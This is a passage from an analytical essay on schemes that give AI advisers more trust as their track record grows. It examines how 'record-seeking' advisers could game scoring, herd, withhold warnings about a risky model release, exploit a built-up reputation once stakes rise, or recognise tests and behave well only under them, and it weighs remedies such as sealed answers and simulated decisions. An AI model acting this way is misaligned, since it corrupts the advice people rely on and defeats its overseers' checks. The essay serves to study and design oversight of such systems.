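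If the models were too cautious, an incentive to protect their record would be only one possible explanation. They could also have learned a cautious style from text, and even training on outcomes would do little to correct it, because the Brier score barely penalizes small misstatements of probability.

### Results from forecasting tournaments

AI forecasters improved quickly during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) said that professional human forecasters were still ahead, and cited projections that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled humans on its ForecastBench test. On September 5th, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

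Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that "parity" means the difference between the two groups was too small to distinguish from chance. Its author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls the tournament placings more like "exhibition results" than the results of strict head-to-head contests. Placings also can't show whether an entry exaggerated, because an honest, accurate system and a lucky exaggerator can both finish near the top, as in contests between human forecasters.

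These results matter for selection because the companies behind the systems sell forecasts. Preseen's co-founder told The Straits Times, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers. Another forecasting company, Mantic, has worked for the British government. Preseen missed the top five in September's Cup, but one of its developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Customers are more likely to hear about a record like that than about the many people who used similar methods and lost their stake.

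Developers select among their own systems as well. Hindustan Times describes how they can give an AI system only the information available before a past event, then change its instructions and see how its forecast changes. This is a sensible way to find better instructions, but it also selects lucky ones. Suppose a company tries 20 sets of instructions on the same 100 questions, and each set has a long-run accuracy of 70%, with independent errors. The set that scores best will get about 78% of those questions right, then fall back to 70% on new ones.

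Tournaments also use ordinary forecasting questions, such as "Will this company's sales rise?", while a strategist needs to answer questions about the effect of a decision, such as "How would closing the factory affect sales?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are about what will happen if something else does, than on ordinary ones. Experts told Astral Codex Ten that they expected AI to improve gradually at conditional questions but thought it was still worse at them than the best human forecasters.

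### Reasoning about the evaluator

Models change their behaviour when told how they will be marked. In the SimpleQA experiment with four leading models, the researchers also told each model how much credit it would get for abstaining. The models abstained more often as the credit rose, even though they had no new information about the questions. Reasoning about an evaluator would produce this change, but so would following an instruction. The models still answered too often. When a wrong answer lost three or nine times as many points as a right answer earned, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

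None of these studies gave a model larger decisions as its record grew, so none measured whether it would withhold dissent to protect that record. An experiment could give a model strong evidence against a view that its evaluator holds. Experimenters would tell the model in one version that its marks determine whether it gets more important work, and in the other that nobody will keep a record. The evidence and the evaluator's view would be the same in both, so if the model dissented less often in the first version, the difference would come from the promise of more important work.

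Even that result could be imitation. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that models are extremely sensitive to accounts of human behaviour in their training text, and that scientific studies of human bias can lead models to show the same bias. A model that has read about cautious officials might write like one whenever its instructions mention promotion. A third version of the experiment could promise promotion for well-founded dissent. A model responding to the promotion rule would then speak up, but one only imitating cautious officials would still stay quiet.

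## What would record-seeking do to a scheme that gives AI advisers more trust as their record grows?

The promise of more important work, which that experiment used, is also central to a promotion scheme. Such a scheme starts an AI adviser on small decisions and gives it larger ones as its record grows. Several proposals contain parts of this scheme, but none sets out the whole.

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden argues that if AI systems start answering important real-world questions early, people will later have more evidence for judging how far to trust the systems and the organizations behind them. He doesn't say how good a record should be before an adviser gets more responsibility, or which decisions should come next.

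Other supporters of AI strategic advisers come closer to a full scheme. They want the advisers to earn deep trust through consistent, verifiable performance. The first systems might be mediocre, but people would learn where to rely on them, and somewhat better systems could then help people decide how to proceed. The plan increases trust gradually but sets no fixed thresholds or order of decisions.

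Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) expects forecasting tools to attract users by developing an "impressive, legible track record", but it doesn't propose assigning decisions based on that record. It also warns of "trust lock-in", in which an early but mediocre tool wins people's trust and better rivals can't displace it.

### The scheme in five steps

Suppose an AI company combines these ideas and uses an AI adviser for its own decisions. The adviser begins with small questions, such as whether a supplier will deliver on time. If its record is good enough, it moves on to budgets, and eventually to whether the company should release a new model.

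| Step | What the company does | What a record-seeking adviser does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Questions chosen | Decides which questions will count | Steers towards easy questions that resolve soon |
| 2. Answers given | Asks for a forecast or recommendation | Shades its answer, herds, or exaggerates to stand out |
| 3. Marks awarded | Compares answers with outcomes, or uses its own judgment | Agrees with the evaluator, or recommends actions with predictable results |
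| 4. Bar passed | Promotes advisers above a pass mark, or the one in the lead | Hedges or gambles, depending on the score it still needs |
| 5. Larger decisions assigned | Consults the adviser on more important matters | Withholds warnings that could damage its record |

These gains can add up. An adviser that gained half a percentage point at each of the first four steps would finish two points ahead of an equally able adviser that did none of this. Care at one step may not repair the damage from another. For example, an evaluator who marks every answer correctly still can't mark answers to questions that nobody asked.

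AI systems might run the early steps too. Forethought's 2024 essay describes how short-range forecasters could be trained by having some AI systems write questions about the next day's newspaper, others answer them, and others mark the answers. A company could collect thousands of marks a week this way, but only for events that newspapers report within a day.

### When both advisers have the same record

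The company wants to know whether its adviser is a record-seeker or is decision-minded, meaning that it cares about the decisions. By Bayes' rule, when the company sees a record, it should multiply its odds that the adviser is a record-seeker by the likelihood ratio. This is the probability that a record-seeker would produce that record divided by the probability that a decision-minded adviser would.

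Suppose a quarter of advisers are record-seekers, so the odds that a given adviser is one are 1 to 3. An adviser has answered 320 of 400 questions correctly. If both kinds of adviser are right 80% of the time, each has about a 5% chance of getting exactly 320 right. The likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.05 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 3, as they would even with a record of 400,000 answers.

A proper scoring rule can reward a record-seeker for the same honest forecasts that a decision-minded adviser would give anyway. The company then learns nothing about what either adviser would do when a good record and a good decision conflict.

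The company could learn more from a single question on which they conflict than from all 400. Suppose that when an adviser has serious doubts about a popular plan, a decision-minded adviser would voice them 80% of the time and a record-seeker 20% of the time. If the adviser voices doubts, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the chance that it is a record-seeker falls from 25% to about 8%. If it supports the plan, its answer is harder to interpret, because the company usually can't tell whether it had doubts.

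### Picking the leader

Record-seeking may improve an adviser's record. Suppose a record-seeking adviser is right 82% of the time, an adviser focused on decision quality is right 80% of the time, and each answers 400 independent questions. On average, they will get 328 and 320 right. The standard deviation of the gap is about 11 answers, so the record-seeker will finish ahead about 76% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties.

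That figure assumes the two advisers' errors are unrelated. AI advisers with similar training may answer most questions the same way, which makes luck less important. If the two answered the same 400 yes-or-no questions and disagreed on only 40, the record-seeker would finish ahead about 90% of the time.

A longer record makes the problem worse. With 4,000 separate questions each, the record-seeker would finish ahead about 99% of the time. The company would almost certainly identify the adviser with the higher long-run score, but that is the wrong adviser if its extra two points come from distortion.

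Repeated promotions would also raise the share of record-seekers among trusted advisers. Suppose one in ten advisers is a record-seeker, and the company promotes every adviser that gets at least 328 of 400 questions right. About 53% of the record-seekers would pass, compared with 17% of the others. Even if none of them knew the scheme existed, record-seekers would make up about a quarter of the advisers left after one review, half after a second review with new questions, and three-quarters after a third.

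An adviser can also hurt its own record by trying to improve a decision. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser that anticipates how the listener will combine its advice with other views. Suppose a committee expects a project to take 10 weeks, the adviser expects 14, and the committee will settle on the average. If the adviser says 14, the committee will plan for 12. If it says 18, the committee will plan for 14, but if the project then takes 14 weeks, the adviser's record will show a four-week error. This exaggeration is dishonest, and it works only while the committee takes the adviser's figure at face value. Still, the adviser with the worse record may have caused the better decision.

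Comparing advisers can distort their answers further. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, find that two competing experts can both report honestly when they start with equal reputations. As the title suggests, an expert with a head start may prefer a less informative comparison. Suppose one adviser has one more right answer than its rival, with one question left before the review. If it answers second, it can guarantee its lead by repeating its rival's answer, even if its own information supports a different one.

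### An adviser that doubts a release

The company now plans to release a new AI model, and everyone involved supports the plan. Some people most want trustworthy AI advisers for this type of decision. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, argues that such advisers would tell people to avoid an uncontrolled acceleration in AI development if it was truly dangerous. He also warns that companies developing these systems have a strong incentive to push subtly against concerns about catastrophe.

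Everyone else at the company puts the chance of a serious incident within a year at 5%. The adviser's evidence justifies 30%. An incident would lose the company 10 units, while a delay would lose it 1 and give the developers time to prevent the incident. Releasing the model now has an expected loss of 3 units, so the company should delay, even though the release would probably go well.

The adviser can dissent by saying 30% and recommending a delay, or agree by saying 5% and recommending release. Its Brier score for this question would then be:

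| | Release goes ahead and causes an incident | Release goes ahead safely | Company delays and no incident follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser dissents | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Adviser agrees | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

If the company will go ahead whatever the adviser says, the Brier score favours honesty. The adviser expects a score of 0.21 if it dissents and 0.27 if it agrees. But this is one question among 400, so agreeing would worsen its expected mean score by only 0.00016, and almost any other benefit from agreeing would outweigh that.

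If the company instead counts right and wrong recommendations, the adviser has a 70% chance of being right if it agrees and a 30% chance if it dissents. If it dissented and was wrong, it would also be the only one wrong, while everyone would share the mistake if it agreed.

When the adviser dissents and the company listens, the adviser saves it 2 units on average. As with the insulated pipes, the adviser's record still gets worse relative to its colleagues' if no incident follows. The company might instead cancel the question because the planned release never took place, and then the warning would not appear in the record. The adviser would get proper credit if the developers used the delay to look for a flaw and found one.

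The adviser might also agree, and the company might then delay the release for another reason, such as a regulator's objection. The adviser would then get an excellent score of 0.0025 for a recommendation that would have lost the company 2 units on average.

Overall, if the company follows half of such warnings, the adviser's dissent has only a 15% chance of ending in a visible incident that proves its colleagues too optimistic. Even then, the incident might come after the adviser's next review. If that review is in three months and an incident could happen at any time in the next year, the evaluator may have to rely on what the committee thought of the advice.

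The adviser could also be mistaken. If the true risk is 5%, releasing the model has an expected cost of only 0.5, and the delay wastes money. Either way, the company sees a dissent followed by no incident, so it can't protect itself by assuming that a lone dissenter is right.

### Starting with small matters

It makes sense to start a new adviser on small decisions, because its mistakes will do little harm while the company learns about it. There is also some theory behind this approach. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) ask how a decision-maker should promote an adviser through increasingly important decisions. In their model, however, the decision-maker is the one who may have a hidden bias.

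The right decision is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The adviser knows which it is and wants the decision-maker to choose it. An unbiased decision-maker wants the same, but a biased one prefers a number higher by *b*. If she chooses that number, the adviser will see that she is biased and stop giving her useful information. The loss from a wrong decision is the squared error multiplied by the stakes.

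With two decisions, a biased decision-maker who restrains herself on the first loses *b*² times its stakes. If she gives in to her bias, she will have to make the second decision without advice. Her best unbiased guess would be halfway between 0 and 1, so she would lose a quarter of the second decision's stakes for lack of information. The two losses are equal when the second decision matters 4*b*² times as much as the first. Atakan and colleagues find that when the decision-maker's initial reputation is bad enough, setting the stakes in this ratio is best for both sides. If *b* is 1, each decision should matter four times as much as the one before. If *b* is below one-half, the stakes should shrink over time.

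The same model shows how little good behaviour on small decisions can reveal. In one example with ten decisions, a bias of 1 and a 90% chance that the decision-maker is biased, the arrangement that is best for the adviser has even a biased decision-maker behave perfectly on the first six decisions. Those six together account for about 0.4% of the total stakes. Her good behaviour on them gives the adviser no evidence about whether she is biased, so the adviser still puts the chance at 90%. If she also behaves well on the next three, it falls to 50%. A biased decision-maker will certainly follow her bias on the tenth decision, which accounts for three-quarters of the total stakes.

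In the model, starting small works by giving the biased decision-maker a reason to behave well, without exposing her early. Exposing her at the beginning would benefit neither side, because useful communication would then stop. But a company that can easily replace its adviser might prefer to find out immediately whether the adviser is biased.

Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, had people play two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The players could choose how to divide the stakes between the rounds. According to Atakan and colleagues, they chose to put the smaller stakes in the first round, which was also the strategy with the highest payoffs.

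Neither result covers an adviser that harms decisions to protect its reputation. Atakan and colleagues leave open what happens when reputation creates bad incentives, as in Morris's model, and ask whether the important decisions should come first. Morris's flood adviser gives a reason to think so. In the earlier example, an adviser who cared only about good decisions would hide a warning if a later decision mattered about 34 times as much. If the stakes in a promotion scheme grow tenfold at each step, decisions two promotions away matter 100 times as much as today's. Even a well-meaning adviser might then keep quiet about the release so that the company will listen to it on something bigger. The ratio would differ in other cases, but steeply rising stakes make such silence more attractive.

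Rising stakes also affect when an adviser with its own agenda will act on that agenda. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) describes how someone with uncertain motives can become credible by providing accurate and valuable information, and when they benefit from exploiting that reputation. Suppose an adviser can misuse its position once before the company removes it, and gains as much as the decision is worth. Faced with decisions worth 1, 10 and 100, it will advise honestly on the first two and misuse its position on the third.

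In Schottmüller's model, the adviser can earn a bonus by recommending one particular option, and only the threat of dismissal restrains it. If both sides know which consultation will be the last, the threat can't restrain the adviser then, so it will recommend its bonus option. The decision-maker will therefore dismiss the adviser before the last consultation. That means the threat can't restrain the adviser in the consultation before that either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. A company would face this problem if it promoted an adviser to a final decision with no others after it.

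In Schottmüller's model, when the relationship has no fixed end, the decision-maker values the adviser most while the adviser's competence is still in doubt, because a few bad results could then get the adviser dismissed. Schottmüller cites Jack Grubman, a financial analyst whom American regulators fined $15 million and banned from the industry for life in 2003 for misconduct. Investors had stopped listening to his advice by then, but apparently not because they thought he was incompetent, since a company's share price rose when it hired him as a consultant a year later.

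### Whether chasing a score builds skill

A supporter of the scheme could reply that an adviser has to become good at forecasting to get a good record. This is largely true under a proper scoring rule, and training on outcomes has made some AI forecasts more accurate. The record-seeker's 82% might therefore reflect real skill.

Suppose it does, but the record-seeker stays quiet whenever a decision calls for an unwelcome warning, and so gets all of those decisions wrong. It gets 82% of the remaining decisions right, while the other adviser gets 80% of every type right. If all decisions matter equally, the record-seeker is the better adviser only if fewer than 2.4% of decisions, or about one in 41, call for an unwelcome warning.

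The share may be well below that for questions about suppliers and well above it for questions about releases. If so, the company would be right to use the record-seeker for supplier questions but wrong to promote it. The skill may also be less useful after a promotion, when more questions are about the effects of a decision.

Forethought's 2024 essay suggests that researchers could use forecasts of events one to twelve months away to find out which types of reasoning work, then apply the lessons to longer forecasts. Finnveden wants those lessons in a form people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to succeed. People could then judge whether a lesson still applies, which they can't do from a high score alone.

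A long career might also discourage record-seeking. Klein and Mylovanov found that a patient adviser will eventually be honest if competent advisers are accurate enough. But each promotion moves the adviser to harder questions with fewer outcomes, so it is less accurate and has fewer rounds when the company relies on it most. A developer may also replace the model before those outcomes arrive, and the new version would then inherit the old model's record.

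### Questions with clear answers

Forethought's 2026 article argues that AI-driven research can probably improve forecasting tools "without severe ground truth problems", meaning that people can check the answers. It contrasts forecasting with conceptual research, where a system trained to please human judges might become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. It links this danger to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people aim at it.

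Forethought's view of forecasting is reasonable for small questions, such as whether a supplier delivered on time, which can be settled without philosophical argument. But a record can mislead even when every mark in it is correct, because the evaluator also relies on the questions being well chosen and assumes that good answers to them predict good advice elsewhere.

Forethought notes in a footnote that very long-run forecasts are hard to check even though they have definite answers. Finnveden goes further and says that developers will have no ground-truth data for training on forecasts more than a year ahead, so they will have to rely on human feedback. The adviser would then be scored on the evaluator's opinion instead of the outcome, which would give it a reason to agree with the evaluator.

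The other qualification is that a trusted forecast can affect the event it predicts. Forethought thinks this would become serious only once AI forecasters were very trusted, leaving plenty of time to prepare. That may be true of public forecasts, which have to influence many people to change an election or a market. But inside a company, an adviser trusted by just one committee could stop a release, and a promotion scheme would be designed to give it that trust.

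Yearly reviews would also come too soon to catch some mistakes. If a release does harm that takes just over three years to appear, the adviser that recommended it could pass three reviews, and be trusted with larger decisions after each one, before the mistake entered its record.

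## Which changes to the scheme would reduce the distortion, and what do they cost?

To change what advisers gain by distorting their answers, the company has to change which questions count, how it marks the answers, what a good mark earns or who sees the advice. Most of these changes remove one reason to distort but create another. The company could also review its advisers less often, which would catch more mistakes that show up late but wouldn't change what advisers gain by distorting their answers.

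### Assigned questions

To keep an adviser from improving its record by avoiding hard questions, the company could draw questions at random from the decisions it faces and score a missing answer as a forecast at the usual rate. If 30% of such questions resolve "yes", a blank would count as a forecast of 30%. Under the Brier score, an adviser never expects a worse score from an honest answer than from a blank, so it has nothing to gain by leaving one. The training experiments that gave models credit for abstaining show that the way blanks are scored affects models' behavior, but they didn't test strategic advice.

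Random assignment wastes some expertise. With 100 easy and 100 hard questions, Clara and David got 160 right when each took the kind that suited them, but they would get 156 if they split both kinds evenly. An adviser who must answer every question may also bluff, as Backus and Little's model predicts, and whoever assigns the questions can favour one adviser over another.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) suggests scoring a vague statement by averaging over its plausible readings. If "a recession is coming" could equally mean within one year or within three, and a recession starts in the second year, the adviser would get half a mark. To stop people from playing safe or deleting claims that later look wrong, Forethought would also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes them. That would discourage silence, but it would also reward advisers for sounding interesting.

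### Sealed answers and credit for beating the consensus

Having advisers submit their answers before they see anyone else's prevents copying. Suppose ten advisers, each right 70% of the time with independent errors, consider a question with two equally likely answers. If they speak in turn and herd as in the earlier example, the answer they settle on is right about 84% of the time. If each submits an honest answer before seeing the others' answers, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

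Sealing the answers stops advisers from seeing the consensus, but they still know the prior and can favor it over their own signal. The retailer's adviser, for example, hid its Low signal without hearing from anyone else. A language model may also be able to guess the consensus because it learned from the same text as its rivals.

Sealed answers also stop advisers from learning from one another. The company could ask for a second answer after discussion and score both, but an adviser that wants to look consistent would revise too little.

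Credit for beating the consensus removes the reward for repeating it. Let *c* be the consensus probability, *p* what the adviser believes and *y* what it says. If its credit is the consensus's Brier score minus its own, it expects

(*p* − *c*)² − (*y* − *p*)²

The second term is zero when an adviser reports honestly, and an adviser who repeats the consensus always scores zero. Advisers also gain little by choosing easy questions, because the consensus already gets them right. *AIA Forecaster* found that an AI system could improve on market prices, which shows that evaluators can detect when an adviser adds something to the consensus.

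On the release question, colleagues put the chance of an incident at 5%, and the adviser believes it is 30%. If the release will go ahead anyway, an honest forecast has an expected credit of 0.0625, but the actual credit is 0.41 after an incident and −0.09 without one. It would take about 54 independent disagreements like this for the adviser's expected average credit to be two standard errors above zero.

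This credit also gives the adviser a reason to withhold evidence from its colleagues until the company records the consensus. If it convinces them before then, they will say 30% too and the adviser will earn no credit. The company can record the consensus early, but it can't stop advisers from withholding evidence in earlier conversations.

### Weights for stakes and smooth rewards

Multiplying each mark by the stakes would make large decisions count for more. Honesty remains the best strategy under a proper scoring rule if the company fixes the weights in advance and the answer can't affect the outcome.

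Weighting decisions by their stakes lets a few of them dominate the record, as in the earlier example with nine decisions worth 1 unit and one worth 100. Statisticians measure how much information a weighted average contains by dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives 109²/10,009, or about 1.2, so the company learns little more from the ten decisions than it would from one. Weighting by the square root of the stakes raises the figure to 3.3 but undervalues the large decision. Advisers would also have a reason to argue that the questions they expect to do well on are the important ones.

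A reward that rises smoothly as the score improves removes the reason to hedge or gamble near a pass mark. For example, the company might increase an adviser's weight in its decisions by the same amount for every 0.01 improvement in the adviser's mean Brier score. Each adviser then gains most by aiming for the best expected score.

Such a company can't just withhold rewards for poor scores. Suppose an adviser earns nothing for a score of 0.25 or worse, and one unit of trust for every 0.01 below that. An adviser that thinks an event is 50% likely earns nothing by saying so. If it says 100%, it has an even chance of earning 25 units and otherwise earns nothing, so it has a reason to exaggerate. To prevent this, the company has to let bad scores reduce the trust an adviser already has, but a new adviser has none to lose. Some decisions also can't be divided into shares, such as whether to release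 a model.

### Bonuses for warnings and marks for reasoning

The right bonus for a successful warning rises with the stakes, so the company has to estimate them, as well as what advisers gain and lose by speaking up. In the engineer's case, if the company thought a fault would cost 40 when it would really cost 20, it would pay a bonus of 7.75 instead of 3.75. The engineer would then recommend inspecting a machine with a 3% chance of a fault, even though the inspection costs 1 and saves only 0.6 on average. The evidence for this remedy comes only from models.

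An adviser paid bonuses for confirmed warnings would also concentrate on problems that leave evidence, such as cracks in machines, and say less about releases.

Judging the adviser's reasoning avoids this problem, because the evaluator can mark it before anyone knows the outcome. Baron and Hershey's experiments support marking it that early, since students who knew how a decision had turned out couldn't ignore the outcome when they rated the decision. The evaluator can also give credit for stating conditions and admitting uncertainty.

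However, the score is then the evaluator's opinion, which gives the adviser the reason Prendergast describes to agree with the evaluator. It also rewards reasoning that sounds good. Using another AI system as the evaluator doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to evaluate that system. Forethought asks how developers can make errors in the first systems shrink instead of compounding, and it recommends systems that leave a trail outsiders can inspect.

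A company could also agree to have a more trusted evaluator grade today's strategy in ten years, and ask forecasters now to predict that grade. Their predictions would give quick feedback on questions that take years to settle. But the adviser would be aiming for what forecasters expect the evaluator to like, which may differ from good strategy.

### When seeing the advice makes it worse

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that letting the evaluator see everything the adviser says can backfire. In its model, an agent who cares only about appearing able makes a choice. The principal, who employs the agent, may see only whether the choice was right, or may also see the choice itself.

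Suppose a geologist decides whether to drill, and half of all sites have oil. Able geologists always recognize oil, but at a dry site their tests are right only half the time. Weak geologists' tests are right half the time everywhere. Half of geologists are able, and the owner eventually learns whether there was oil even if nobody drills. If geologists follow their tests and the owner sees their choices, the owner should revise the 50% chance that a geologist is able as follows:

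| Geologist's choice | Site has oil | Site is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Drills | 67% | 50% |
| Walks away | 0% | 50% |

Drilling never looks worse than walking away and sometimes looks better, so all geologists will drill, even those whose tests indicate a dry site. They will be right half the time, and the owner will learn nothing about their ability.

If the owner instead sees only whether the choice was right, the owner's estimate of the chance that the geologist is able rises to 60% after a success and falls to 33% after a failure. (Prat's manuscript prints 40% for failure, but Bayes' rule gives 33%, and the argument works either way.) The geologist wants to be right and so follows the test. The decision is right 62.5% of the time, and the owner also learns something about the geologist's ability.

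Hiding the choice helps only when one test result is much stronger evidence of high ability than the other. If able geologists recognized at least 75% of dry sites, they could follow their tests even with the owner watching. The owner would then do better to watch, because the choices would be just as good and the owner would learn more about each geologist's ability.

An owner who promises not to look at a geologist's choice will find the promise hard to keep, because once the geologist has followed the test, the choice is useful evidence of ability. Prat finds that the owners who should make this promise are the ones who would later gain most by breaking it. An AI company that logs every answer may struggle to make such a promise believable.

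Prat also finds that it is safer to reveal choices when the principal is more likely to see the results, because fear of failure discourages conformity. This is an argument for releasing advice only after its consequences are known. In Sweden, for example, citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out.

For a promotion scheme, the company could let its committee read the advice but show the evaluator only the marks until the outcomes are known. But an evaluator who sees only marks can't judge the reasoning or notice if the adviser chose easy questions.

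Some real-world evidence fits the theory. Prat cites a 1992 study suggesting that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though pension fund investors talk to managers about strategy while mutual fund investors mostly look at returns. The two kinds of fund differ in many other ways, so the study supports the theory only weakly.

Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that even seeing the results can harm the principal when one kind of error does more harm than the other, because it may push the expert towards whichever action is most likely to be right. On the release question, that action is to go ahead, since there is a 70% chance of no incident, even though the company loses on average by doing so.

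### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The US Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, provided an unusual test of transparency. It had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that transcripts still existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish all new ones with a five-year delay.

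Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared how often members disagreed with Greenspan's proposals before and after the change. They used what members said in 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997, because formal votes hide most disagreement. Members voiced less dissent once they knew the public would read their words. In a VoxEU column, Meade and Stasavage added that prepared statements had replaced many of the off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions.

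The economy and other things also changed over those years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) therefore compares newer and more experienced members in the same meetings. Newer members have more to prove, so publication should affect them more. The paper follows the 19 people who were on the committee when the policy changed, from four years before to four years after, and uses software to measure what they talked about.

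Newer members prepared more for the discussion of the economy. Their use of numbers rose relative to that of colleagues with 20 more years of experience, by about 48% of the average before publication, and they raised a wider range of topics. In the later discussion of what to do about interest rates, they held back. Relative to the same colleagues, they made 34% fewer statements and asked 52% fewer questions, again as a share of the earlier average. They also kept to fewer topics and used language that the software associated with agreement.

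The evidence for conformity is mixed. When Hansen and colleagues applied their method to Meade and Stasavage's own measure of dissent, newer members seemed to dissent less, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Hansen and colleagues cite an experiment by Fehrler and Hughes as laboratory evidence that transparency leads to conformity.

Hansen and colleagues also found that newer members had more influence on what other members, particularly Greenspan, later discussed. They conclude that better preparation probably helped at least as much as conformity hurt. But a topic can spread through a meeting without improving the decision.

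In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to measure whether the advice itself improved, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before publication, the committee's governors, whom the U.S. president appoints, disagreed with the chair 29% of the time. Publication reduced the governors' rate of disagreement by about 10 percentage points and the regional bank presidents' rate by about 4.

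Yet Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that publication made correct recommendations more likely overall, although it improved advice in recessions and worsened it in booms. Members suppressed their own policy leanings to look competent and unbiased, and this benefit generally outweighed the distortions. A fall in dissent therefore doesn't prove that advice got worse.

Nobody directly observes which recommendation was correct, so the researchers infer it from economic forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations. The estimate therefore depends heavily on their model. The finding also may not apply to an adviser that has no leaning to suppress and dissents only because of its evidence.

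Publication made regional presidents pay more attention to unemployment in their own districts, perhaps because people there could now read what the presidents had said. An AI adviser might also adapt its answers to whoever reads them, so who reads them matters as well as whether they are published.

### Asking copies of the same adviser

The company can give many fresh copies of an AI adviser the same evidence and change one detail. This wouldn't work with a central banker, who would remember being asked the question before.

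One way to test for herding is to tell some copies of the adviser that most of the committee favours a release, and tell others that most of it favours a delay. An honest adviser may reasonably learn something from a majority, so the instructions should also say that the committee has seen no evidence that the adviser lacks. Suppose 20 of 100 copies recommend a delay in the first group and 40 of 100 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

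Forethought proposes similar "flip tests" that swap the company, ideology or client attached to a position, or the user's apparent opinion. Its other tests of what it calls epistemic virtue would score probabilities with proper scoring rules and penalize hedging that obscures the model's position. A "pedantic mode" test would extract every claim that a careful reader might attribute to the model and check it against sources.

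These changes are only proposals. Flip tests measure consistency, so a model that always recommends release would pass. A penalty for hedging could also lead a model to drop conditions that matter. Forethought wants public rankings to give developers a reason to improve their models. Rankings also give developers a reason to train for the tests, so Forethought suggests changing the methods from time to time.

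Developers can also train a model only on text written before a certain date, then ask it about what happened next. Forethought thinks such models could greatly improve research on forecasting methods. With a model trained only on text written through 2015, the company could score ten-year forecasts today instead of waiting a decade.

The training text must contain no later information. A forecaster that is right 70% of the time would appear to be right 73% of the time if its training text contained the answers to one question in ten. People writing the questions today also know which events turned out to matter. The model trained on old text is also not the model the company wants to promote, and we can't learn from history what would have followed from decisions that nobody took.

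The most direct test for record-seeking is the experiment proposed earlier, which compares answers that count towards a record with answers that supposedly don't. A company that ran it on its own adviser would learn which answers to distrust. But the company must record the unscored answers to compare them, and a model trained on text about this practice may answer as if a record is being kept even when told otherwise.

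### Models that recognize a test

All of these checks become weaker if the adviser can tell a test from a real decision. In the earlier example, decision-minded advisers voiced their doubts 80% of the time and record-seekers 20%, so one voiced doubt lowered the chance that the adviser was a record-seeker from 25% to about 8%.

Suppose that a record-seeker recognizes nine tests in ten and copies the decision-minded adviser on those. It will voice doubts in 74% of tests. A voiced doubt would reduce the chance that the adviser is a record-seeker only from 25% to about 24%, and the company would need about 18 voiced doubts to learn as much as it did from one before. A gap between scored and unscored answers is still a warning sign, but the absence of a gap is only weak evidence that the adviser is not a record-seeker.

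The SimpleQA experiment showed that recent models adjust to marking rules. But the researchers announced the rules, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would work out for itself that a question was a test.

*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) describes a theoretical remedy by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024). The decision-maker simulates the task and keeps the AI system from remembering earlier rounds. The system then can't tell whether the current round is real, so it can't save its bad advice for the real decision.

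This works best for decisions that the company can imitate convincingly. It could produce a thousand realistic supplier questions, but a planned release involves months of documents and conversations. A model might detect what a fake one lacked. A model that expects constant tests might also treat the real release as another test.

### Limiting how far advice can move a decision

If the company can't tell whether an adviser is trustworthy, it can limit the damage from bad advice. Dworczak and Smolin study a decision-maker who knows the chance that an adviser is truthful but wants protection against anything the adviser might say if it isn't. Under the best rule, the decision-maker accepts moderate probabilities as stated and replaces extreme ones with the nearest probability inside a "trust region".

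For example, suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and the adviser's evidence always justifies a probability of either 10% or 90%. The adviser has an 80% chance of being truthful. In the worst case, an untruthful adviser reports 10% when it believes 90%, and 90% when it believes 10%. When the adviser says 90%, the company should act on 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. If the chance of truthfulness were 50%, the result would be 50%, so the company should ignore the adviser.

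For yes-or-no questions, the general threshold for advice to be worth having is a one-half chance that the adviser is truthful. With more possible states of the world, the threshold can be much lower. A company with only two options and no private information should usually either trust the adviser fully or ignore it.

This rule doesn't work very well against record-seeking. The company would accept the moderate advice of a record-seeker that herds as stated, but tone down an honest adviser's extreme warning. The company also needs to know how likely its adviser is to be truthful, which an ordinary track record may not reveal.

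The table compares the remedies by the distortion they address, the evidence for them and their main cost.

| Remedy | Distortion addressed | Evidence | Main cost or new incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned questions, with blanks scored | Choosing easy questions, staying silent | Theory, and training experiments on abstaining | Wastes expertise and encourages bluffing |
| Sealed answers | Copying other advisers | Theory | Advisers learn less from one another |
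| Credit for beating the consensus | Herding, choosing easy questions | Theory, and a test against market prices | Advisers withhold evidence from colleagues |
| Marks weighted by stakes | Neglect of large decisions | Theory | A few outcomes dominate the record |
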